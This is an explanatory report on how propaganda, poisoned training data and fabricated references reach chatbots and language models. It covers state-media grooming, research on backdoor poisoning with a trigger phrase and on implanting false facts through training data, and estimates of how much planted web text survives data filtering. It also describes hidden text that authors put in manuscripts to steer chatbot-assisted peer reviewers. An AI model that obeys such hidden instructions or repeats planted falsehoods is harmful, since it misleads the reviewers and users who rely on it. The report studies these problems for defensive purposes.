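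| GDI | Claims that mainstream news hardly covers | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | Cites a hostile-state source | 4% to 35%, depending on language |
| Greene and Shapiro | Ukraine, from propaganda and news | Agrees with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The audits from early 2025 tested older models, but the later audits also changed the questions and the scoring, so comparing their results cannot show how much the models improved.

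### Intent, success and overt state media

The Clock Tower X contract and the Social Design Agency documents leave little doubt that some people place material online to influence chatbots. A contractor's plans are weaker evidence that this works. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and an alarming audit could help them exaggerate it.

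The large studies suggest that the Pravda network has little success with most questions. Two of ISD's 300 answers contained a Pravda link, and the network's 1% share of hostile citations in Latvia is tiny for an operation that publishes millions of articles a year. The network may still be worth running, because automated copying is cheap and an occasional shortage of reliable sources gives it a chance. In FDD's test, Claude cited Pravda when asked a neutral question about the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, although no Pravda page appeared among Google's first 100 results for the same question. People are likely to ask that kind of question during a war, and reliable answers are often scarce.

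Russia's openly state-run outlets appear in far more answers, possibly without any special effort to groom models. According to FDD, state media are prominent because anyone can usually access them. Many independent newspapers charge readers or block AI companies' software, partly because those companies use their work without paying. FDD cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. Newspapers that protect their income this way may therefore make chatbots more likely to repeat a government's version of the same events.

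Companies could exclude the best-known state outlets from their searches, but copies of their articles would remain on other sites. ISD found that ChatGPT, asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, cited a copy of an English-language article by the Russian broadcaster RT on an obscure Azerbaijani website. The article appeared alongside verified sources, and nothing in its web address connected it to RT. State media can also affect an answer when the chatbot does not search, because models learn from it in training. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a *Nature* study of this effect.

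## How false material in training data changes a model

A chatbot can link to a Russian state article it finds through search, but not to one its model learned from in training. However, developers discard much of what they collect from the web, so a planted text has to get past several stages of selection before a model can learn from it.

### From a web page to the weights

Data collection starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Each monthly release of the web archive Common Crawl holds roughly 2 billion items, according to DFRLab. Software extracts the plain text from each page and drops menus and other clutter. Filters then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, low-quality or in the wrong language, and deduplication removes repeated copies. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns from the remaining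 text. Developers then tune it on a much smaller set of examples.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would survive the filtering of training data. They studied reader comments, which let strangers add text to a page they do not own. To avoid posting falsehoods on real websites, they replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

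| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five shares gives 0.13%, so about one attempt in 750 would reach the training data. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl amounts to more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067%). But an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to place that many. The estimate also counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, with no allowance for moderators or spam filters. Deduplication did not stop the comments, probably because it compared whole pages and the text around each comment was different.

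Small technical details can keep text out of the training data. Automated advertisements never reached it because their text does not appear in the saved page. DFRLab found a similar problem with Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names. Its articles load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software does not do, so the archive held pages without the article text.

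Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the most artificial attacks, such as those meant to make the trained model produce nonsense, but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change that model's beliefs. Plausible false claims read like ordinary text, so the rewriting model is likely to keep them.

### Repetition, competing text and the missing source

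Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each piece of text,

loss = −log P(next piece | context, weights)

The loss is zero when the model gives the actual next piece a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls. Suppose that a fraction q of the training passages on some question give a false answer, and the rest give the true one. If the model assigns the false answer a probability p, its average loss on that question is

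−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. On this simple account, an ideally trained model would reproduce the proportions in its data. Three pages claiming that Napoleon won at Waterloo, among 300 accurate ones, would give the false answer a probability of about 1%. But if three pages describe the invented Treaty of Karlsholm and no others mention it, q is 100%.

Real models fall short of this ideal, and a model may learn almost nothing from three pages among billions. Repetition matters because each additional copy moves the weights in the same direction. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models also favour claims from sources that appear trustworthy.

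The loss depends only on the text, so training does not require the model to record where each claim came from. Training also spreads what the model learns across weights that many other documents have shaped. If someone asks for the source of a learned claim, the model can only predict a plausible source, unless it searches the web. It may name the newspaper that published the claim or one that never did.

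### Chinese state media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced the influence of state media from training data to models' answers. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles that reproduced Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for overlapping wording in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl.

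The researchers found the state's wording in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, and 12 times the number that matched Wikipedia's wording in the same kind of search. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would keep most of the state's wording, on pages that do not show where it came from.

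Companies do not publish the training data of their commercial models, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized phrases from state media. They picked 1,000 typical phrases of 20 words and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models had seen the wording in training, but it does not show that the wording affected their answers to political questions.

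To test for such an effect, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, and trained copies of it on further text. One copy received the scripted articles, another received unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. Nearly 80% of the time, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it described China as a democracy.

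This experiment is the study's only direct causal evidence about training, because it is the only one in which the researchers changed the training data and observed the result. It shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and by more than other Chinese text does. But the researchers trained the model on the articles at the end of its pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence. In a commercial model's training data, the articles would be scattered among billions of other pages, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the effect would be.

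For commercial models, the researchers compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, and chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. When a language model did the judging, the researchers found the same pattern with several GPT and Claude models, including on real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party.

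The language of the question clearly caused these differences, since the questions were otherwise the same. The comparison cannot show why. State media in the training data could explain the differences, but so could the views of ordinary Chinese writers or the way companies tune their models differently for each language.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are more positive in some languages, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about China and the United States in the same languages.

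Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that the influence of state media best explains all the results. That seems right, though the studies don't show how large the influence is in any commercial model. They also measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate. The governments may not have been trying to influence models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* says the researchers have no evidence of past attempts to influence them.

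The companies have since retired the models tested in the paper. Messing (2026), a co-author, repeated the main tests on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. Every newer model tested still gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English about Chinese leaders and institutions.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Unlike the Chinese newspapers, the Pravda network probably aims to influence models. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site and found 37 articles in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000. The site publishes a full list of its pages for crawlers, which makes it easy to copy. Even so, 40,000 pages would make up only 0.002% of one monthly Common Crawl release before filtering.

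To find out whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the first sentence of an article and let it continue. Meta had not tuned this version to act as an assistant, so it continues whatever text it receives. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab used a January 2023 article in which RT repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

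The test gave a different result for Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its site Reliable Russian News, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the text. DFRLab concluded that a model will not necessarily learn a page that is in the archive. Meta's own filtering may have removed the site. The model may also have trained on the pages without memorising them, since models can reproduce only a small part of their training data.

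A model can recite an article without treating it as true. Once the context contains RT's opening sentence, the correct prediction is the rest of the article, whether or not the laboratories exist. Asking a tuned version of the model a neutral question about the laboratories would be more informative.

DFRLab acknowledges that its test model is about two generations old and that developers may filter Common Crawl heavily. It still predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit shows that the pages are available to developers who use Common Crawl, so this effect is possible, but DFRLab did not test a model trained on them.

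### How little text is enough

To support its warning, DFRLab cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which it says shows that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model's answers. In that research, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor rather than a false belief. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and random gibberish. Models trained on enough of these documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

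The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Before this, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

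The formula for competing text may explain why the number of the attacker's documents mattered more than their share of the training data. A trigger phrase appears only in those documents, so clean text never contradicts what they teach, and adding more of it does not change q. The result therefore does not carry over to claims that thousands of accurate pages contradict, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. It may apply better to subjects like the Treaty of Karlsholm, but the study did not test any false facts.

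In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the text in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. In one version, they replaced one million of 100 billion pieces of text with false claims about vaccines, using 2,000 AI-written articles (Futurism, *Poison the AI Well*). Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increase was in answers to adversarial prompts, so it may not apply to patients' ordinary questions.

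The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. This is more worrying than the 4.8%, which is a modest effect from a very small amount of text. But Alber and colleagues placed the articles directly in the dataset. An attacker on the open web would have to publish many more to get the same number past the filters. At the 0.13% rate for comments, getting even 250 documents through would take about 190,000 attempts.

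### How firmly a model holds a false fact

Safety researchers sometimes implant false facts on purpose, for instance to see how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. They usually use synthetic document finetuning. A language model generates thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the false fact were true, and the researchers train the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages for each fact.

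The researchers then tested whether the model would use the false fact without a reminder and defend it when challenged. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the normal 350°F. The researchers asked for smart oven software or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, and checked which temperature the answer fitted. They also had another model argue against the false fact for four rounds. Models with implanted facts usually kept to them and often tried to convince their opponent. When the false fact was only in the prompt, models also used it in their answers but often gave it up when challenged.

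The method worked well for plausible claims, such as those about recent events or the technical claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. It was less reliable for claims that contradict basic science. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most plausible ones.

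A model also treats a fact differently depending on whether it comes from the prompt or from training, as Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found with the small model Qwen3-8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* When the ordinary version went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the prompt was the source, which gave readers a clue that something was wrong. Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on up to 10,000 other false facts so that it would treat anything in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. But the trained model still abandoned a false fact more easily when a user challenged it than models that had learned the fact in training.

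Repeating a statement many times does not have the same effect as training on varied documents. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on short false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, using 1,000 for each of several countries. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then used the models' answers to seven yes-or-no questions to pick the capital from eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements. They also led to more wrong choices of other cities, because they mixed the true and the false fact. Checking direct answers can therefore exaggerate the effect on later decisions. It can also miss part of it, since some models that still preferred the right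 capital when asked directly gave yes-or-no answers that led to the false one.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained three copies of a model on 100 passages from the posts and asked each copy for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers, 15 mentioned arrests for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on unrelated text. Some of the 15 repeated the story without the false number, so a fact-checker who searched only for "183" would miss them.

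Implanting false facts can also make a model worse at judging whether unrelated things are real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They trained the assistant Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about invented organisations, and the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. When they instead trained the version of the model that had not yet been tuned as an assistant, then transferred the changes to the assistant, the figure was 25%, though the assistant accepted the invented organisations just as firmly. A falsehood that a model learns in pretraining may therefore cause fewer obvious side effects than one that researchers add later.

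All these experiments used high proportions of false material. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training text, and half of the documents in the cake experiment supported the false temperature. False web pages rarely reach such proportions except on very narrow subjects, so the experiments show how firmly a falsehood can become fixed in a model but do not measure how easily an outsider could put it there.

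### Whether only retraining can remove a falsehood

In experiments, further training has weakened the effects of manipulated training data. These results do not support DFRLab's claim that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". Souly and colleagues planted another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Their study did not include the full tuning that a commercial assistant receives. Graf and colleagues tested a simple form of tuning on models that they had trained on comments favouring one company over another. The tuning reduced the bias, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

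Developers can also try to correct a particular falsehood. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued a model's pretraining on material containing false claims. When at least half of the material was false, more than 55% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong. Altering the model's internal activity, a technique called patching, reversed up to 56.8% of the change. If training on synthetic documents can make a model replace a true baking temperature with a false one, a developer should also be able to use such documents to replace a false claim with a true one in a short training run.

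But none of these methods has completely removed a falsehood. In the capitals experiment, further training on the true facts corrected the models' direct answers but did not fully correct decisions that depended on those facts. Correction can also damage a model. After the training on capitals, one model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 4.39 percentage points, and training on true statements caused 4.08 points of that loss. A developer might accept such a loss to correct a dangerous medical claim, but could not repeat it for thousands of minor errors. The developer also has to know about a falsehood before correcting it.

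Retraining has the same limitation, because a new model will learn the old falsehood if the text is still in its training data. The newer models that Messing tested completed phrases from Chinese state media considerably more often than the older ones in the *Nature* study. Their developers evidently had not removed the state's wording from the data.

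## How fabrications enter the scientific literature and return to models

Scientists cite earlier papers so that readers can trace a claim to its evidence. A reference to an invented disease, or to a paper that nobody wrote, looks like a genuine one until somebody checks it. Chatbots search the scientific literature and developers train models on it, so a falsehood that gets into a journal can reappear in a chatbot's answers. An author who trusts such an answer may then repeat the falsehood in another paper.

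### Bixonimania

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore, discoloured eyelids. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show medical students how information gets into language models.

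Two blog posts on Medium introduced the name in mid-March. Two preprints, papers posted online before peer review, followed on 26 April and 6 May. The preprints contain many warning signs. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the author's university does not exist, and the funders include a "Galactic Triad". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory on the USS Enterprise. At least one of the papers states that it is entirely made up.

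Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* lists some answers chatbots gave in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, but others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after those had been ruled out and the conversation had turned to screens.

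The dates help to show where the chatbots found the disease. According to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), Copilot gave its answer on 13 April, 13 days before the first preprint appeared, so it must have relied on the blog posts. (KevinMD dates the paper to 15 March, which is about when the blog posts went up.) Copilot almost certainly found the posts by searching, since four weeks is very little time for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release it. The name was new, so this was a perfect data void. Copilot could not have overlooked the jokes in the preprints, because the preprints were not yet online. Smithsonian magazine gives only the month for the answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, so those could have drawn on the posts, the first preprint or both.

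Osmanovic Thunström had expected the blog posts to be too few to matter and some kind of filter to keep out the preprints. The surprise is understandable if the information had to pass through training data, but a chatbot that searches the web can pick it up from a single page.

The invented disease then reached a peer-reviewed medical journal, *Cureus*, which published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) on 27 November 2024. The article describes 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. In a passage on screen time, it calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites one of the preprints. Banchhor and colleagues had found that patients with more severe dark circles spent longer in front of screens, so the invented disease seemed to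 support their own result. They probably never opened the preprint, because anyone who read it would have noticed that it was a joke.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. According to the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editors lost confidence in the work because of three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the journal acted after a *Nature* reporter asked about the citation, so its own checks had not caught the problem.

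Osmanovic Thunström believes that a mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible because models in other experiments gave more weight to claims that several sources seemed to share, but confirming it would require comparing chatbots' answers from before and after November 2024.

In March 2026, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably a made-up or pseudoscientific label. A few days later, it described the disease as real. Answers vary between attempts, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a chatbot has stopped repeating a falsehood. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at providing accurate medical information. After *Nature* published its report on 7 April, several chatbots began giving corrected answers, perhaps because a search for the name now led to a reliable page about the hoax.

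### Counting references to papers that do not exist

Bixonimania appeared in a preprint, but a language model can also cite a paper that does not exist by combining a likely author, title and journal. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The rate was 28% for papers from 2000 and 99% for papers from 2025, presumably because the models had seen little text about recent work.

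These rates describe what models produce when nobody checks. To find out how many invented references reach print, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and reported the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the procedure. Most references in medical databases carry a number that identifies the record of one paper. For each reference, the team's software fetched that record and compared its title with the one cited. After filtering out harmless differences, such as abbreviated titles, it searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for each title that still did not match. If it found the paper under another identifier,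 it recorded an ordinary mistake, and if it found no such paper, it classed the reference as fabricated.

The audit labelled 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, evidently transposing two digits of the university's own figure.) The system's precision was 91%, the share of references labelled as fabricated that really were. If that rate applies to the whole count, about 360 of the 4,046 were labelled wrongly. Precision does not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

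One in about 24,000 references is a tiny share, but the number was rising fast:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The sharpest increase began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues note that this is when papers written with the help of ChatGPT and its competitors would have started to appear, because journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. They also mention other possible causes, including changes in which journals the database covers.

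Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method on 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team had searched. They looked up every title in large databases, removed items such as news articles and web pages, and tracked the share of titles they still could not find, without trying to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated.

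Some titles had always been impossible to find, because of typing errors or obscure publishers. Until late 2022 this share was fairly stable, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the normal rate of error and attributed the later excess to language models:

fabricated share = share not found now − share not found before ChatGPT

By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections alone would have gained an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

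### Why the two audits differ

Estimates of the share of fabricated references in PubMed Central differ about twentyfold. Near the end of 2025, Topaz's team was finding about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so the rate was about 0.013% of references, compared with the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues reported for August.

Much of the gap probably comes from identifiers. Topaz's team started with 126 million references but could check only the 97.1 million that led to a record. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if a person or a publisher's software had attached a real paper's identifier to it. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suspected that the audit had left out the most blatant fabrications. The same reader had found an article in a materials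 science journal with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could instead be too high, because it counts anything that has made titles harder to find since 2022, and any change in citation habits would add to the excess. They consider the figure a lower bound, however, because they looked only for nonexistent titles and were lenient about spelling.

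Measurement errors can be very large in this field. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), the second version of an audit of 50 survey papers about language models, corrects the first version's result that 17.0% of the papers' citations led to nothing. It explains that software reading a PDF can lose the spaces around an identifier, which then looks invented, or can mistake part of a table for a reference. Zhao and colleagues' comparison over time gives some protection against this problem, since software that misreads PDFs would have misread them in 2021 too.

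*GhostCite* applied another automated check to 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from leading conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 citations (about 0.12%) as potentially problematic. The audits therefore leave the true rate uncertain, though for most journals it is probably between one reference in several thousand and one in a few hundred. The two largest audits do agree on when the increase began.

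### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv has moderators who reject unsuitable submissions, though their job does not include checking every reference. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts, and found that the rate of fabricated references in them was 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were thus stopping some of the worst papers, presumably because of other faults. But 78.8% of the fabricated references were in manuscripts that passed.

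Peer review removed few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing untraceable references with the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Publication in a respected journal gave only limited protection. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly lower rates of fabricated references and the least influential tenth had markedly higher ones, but among the other journals, influence had no consistent relation to the rate.

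Expert reviewers can miss references to nonexistent papers because they seldom look up every reference and the invented ones don't stand out. In one article on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated. Each of the 18 fitted the article's narrow subject, named real urologists as authors and gave a recent year. Editors can miss false references too. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial by the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher retracted the editorial in November 2026.

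Readers who need a cited paper are more likely to discover that it doesn't exist. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a colleague asked the librarian Jessica Waite for two papers cited in an article on bowel surgery. Waite looked up the cited journal issues and found different articles in them. Twelve of the 14 references in the bowel surgery article did not exist.

### Careless authors and the damage they do

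Most of these references probably result from carelessness. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many "are likely honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools without verifying the output". In the Lancet audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. This is what we would expect if authors asked a chatbot for a few more references and pasted them in, whereas someone inventing a whole paper would have little reason to find dozens of real references for it.

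On arXiv, papers with fabricated references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. By 2025, these senior authors had caught up with the comparison group in the number of papers they published. Less experienced authors know fewer of the papers in their field, so they are less likely to notice an invented title. People writing alone or in small teams had the highest rates of fabricated references. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references, although this correlation was moderate (0.44).

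A careless fabrication does much the same damage as a deliberate one. In either case, a doctor who looks for the evidence behind a treatment finds nothing and cannot tell from the reference whether the fabrication was deliberate. Other authors can copy the reference just as easily. Topaz said in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated references and that they had appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

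How much harm a fabricated reference does depends on its role in the argument. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies the ethics of AI at Northwestern University, criticised the Lancet audit for counting all fabricated references alike. A fabricated reference in an introduction may support a true sentence. But in a review article the cited papers are the evidence, and review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). Hosseini also thinks the larger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete but not wholly invented. Zhao and colleagues believe authors more often cite real papers for claims those papers do not make, and the audits would count such references as sound.

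Careless fabrications are less likely than deliberate ones to add up to a false consensus, because careless authors scatter errors over thousands of subjects, while a propagandist or a seller repeats one claim. But the careless errors are not entirely random. When a fabricated reference on arXiv named a real scientist, that person had on average 69% more publications than the scientists in comparable genuine references. Models asked for a likely author tend to name a famous one, so famous scientists get credit for papers they didn't write.

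### Paper mills, invented authors and hidden text

Paper mills are businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Topaz's team found signs of them in the audit. In 2025, for example, the same two people co-authored 11 papers in one surgical journal, which together contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as distant from surgery as gene editing and gut bacteria. One publisher's rate of fabricated references was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Topaz considers the concentration of these references in large open-access journals consistent with earlier findings about paper mills, but weak peer review could produce the same pattern without any fraud.

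Fake papers can also raise citation counts, which universities often consider when they hire and promote. Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, was checking Google Scholar for new citations of her work when she found a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. Retraction Watch reported that the copy's six supposed authors did not exist, though three were listed at the same universities as the real authors. The copy was part of a network of such articles. Although the listed authors were invented, real people in the reference list may benefit, since Google Scholar had counted the copy as a work that cited O'Brien. This does not establish who was behind the network or whether they intended to raise citation counts.

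Getting a fake paper published can be easy. A mathematics educator, tired of invitations from unfamiliar journals, had ChatGPT write a nonsensical paper about pregnant women craving prime numbers and submitted it to an obstetrics journal that had asked for a contribution, which published it. Such a paper would not fool a human reader for long, but the bixonimania case suggests that a search tool might still retrieve it and a chatbot might repeat it.

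Another method targets reviewers who upload manuscripts to a chatbot and ask for an assessment. The chatbot extracts all the text in the file, including text a human reader cannot see. An author can hide a request for a favourable review there, and the chatbot may follow it as if it came from the reviewer. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found such a request in a figure in a preprint, written in tiny letters of the same colour as the graph around them. Similar text has turned up in published papers, and one publisher has retracted an article that contained it.

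These cases show that authors are trying the method but not how often it works. Hidden text can affect a decision only if the reviewer uses a chatbot, the chatbot follows the instruction and the reviewer adopts its opinion, so the chance of success is no higher than the share of reviewers who upload manuscripts. Current models may also rarely follow such instructions. Text hidden in a page's code almost never worked on the search agents that Chen, Ren and colleagues tested, although those agents were recommending products rather than judging a manuscript. Authors have an incentive to try the method even if it rarely works, because hiding the text takes almost no effort and is likely to hurt them only if someone finds it.

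### Retracted papers in AI research tools

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice but usually leaves the text online, marked as retracted. Copies on other websites may not carry the mark, and papers that had already cited the article do not mention the retraction. A language model that was trained on the paper before its retraction has no record of the notice unless it searches for one.

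In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested whether nine free AI tools recognise retracted papers. They chose 15 papers: the ten most cited retracted articles and five retracted shortly before May 2025. For each paper, they asked five questions, as a researcher new to the subject might. They requested an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked every question twice.

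| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers that the tool included in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools in the bottom rows are the ones sold specifically for research. None of them handled any paper correctly throughout, and SciSpace included more than half of the retracted papers in its overviews as if they were sound. A tool built to find highly cited papers might be expected to do badly here, since ten of the 15 papers were chosen for their many citations.

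The column of perfect scores is a harsh measure. A tool that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right for only 59% of the papers (0.9⁵). Labenbacher and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction. The overviews are a better guide to the practical risk, because a researcher who has never heard of a paper will not think to ask whether a journal has retracted it. Even on the overviews, the best tool failed for two of the 15 papers.

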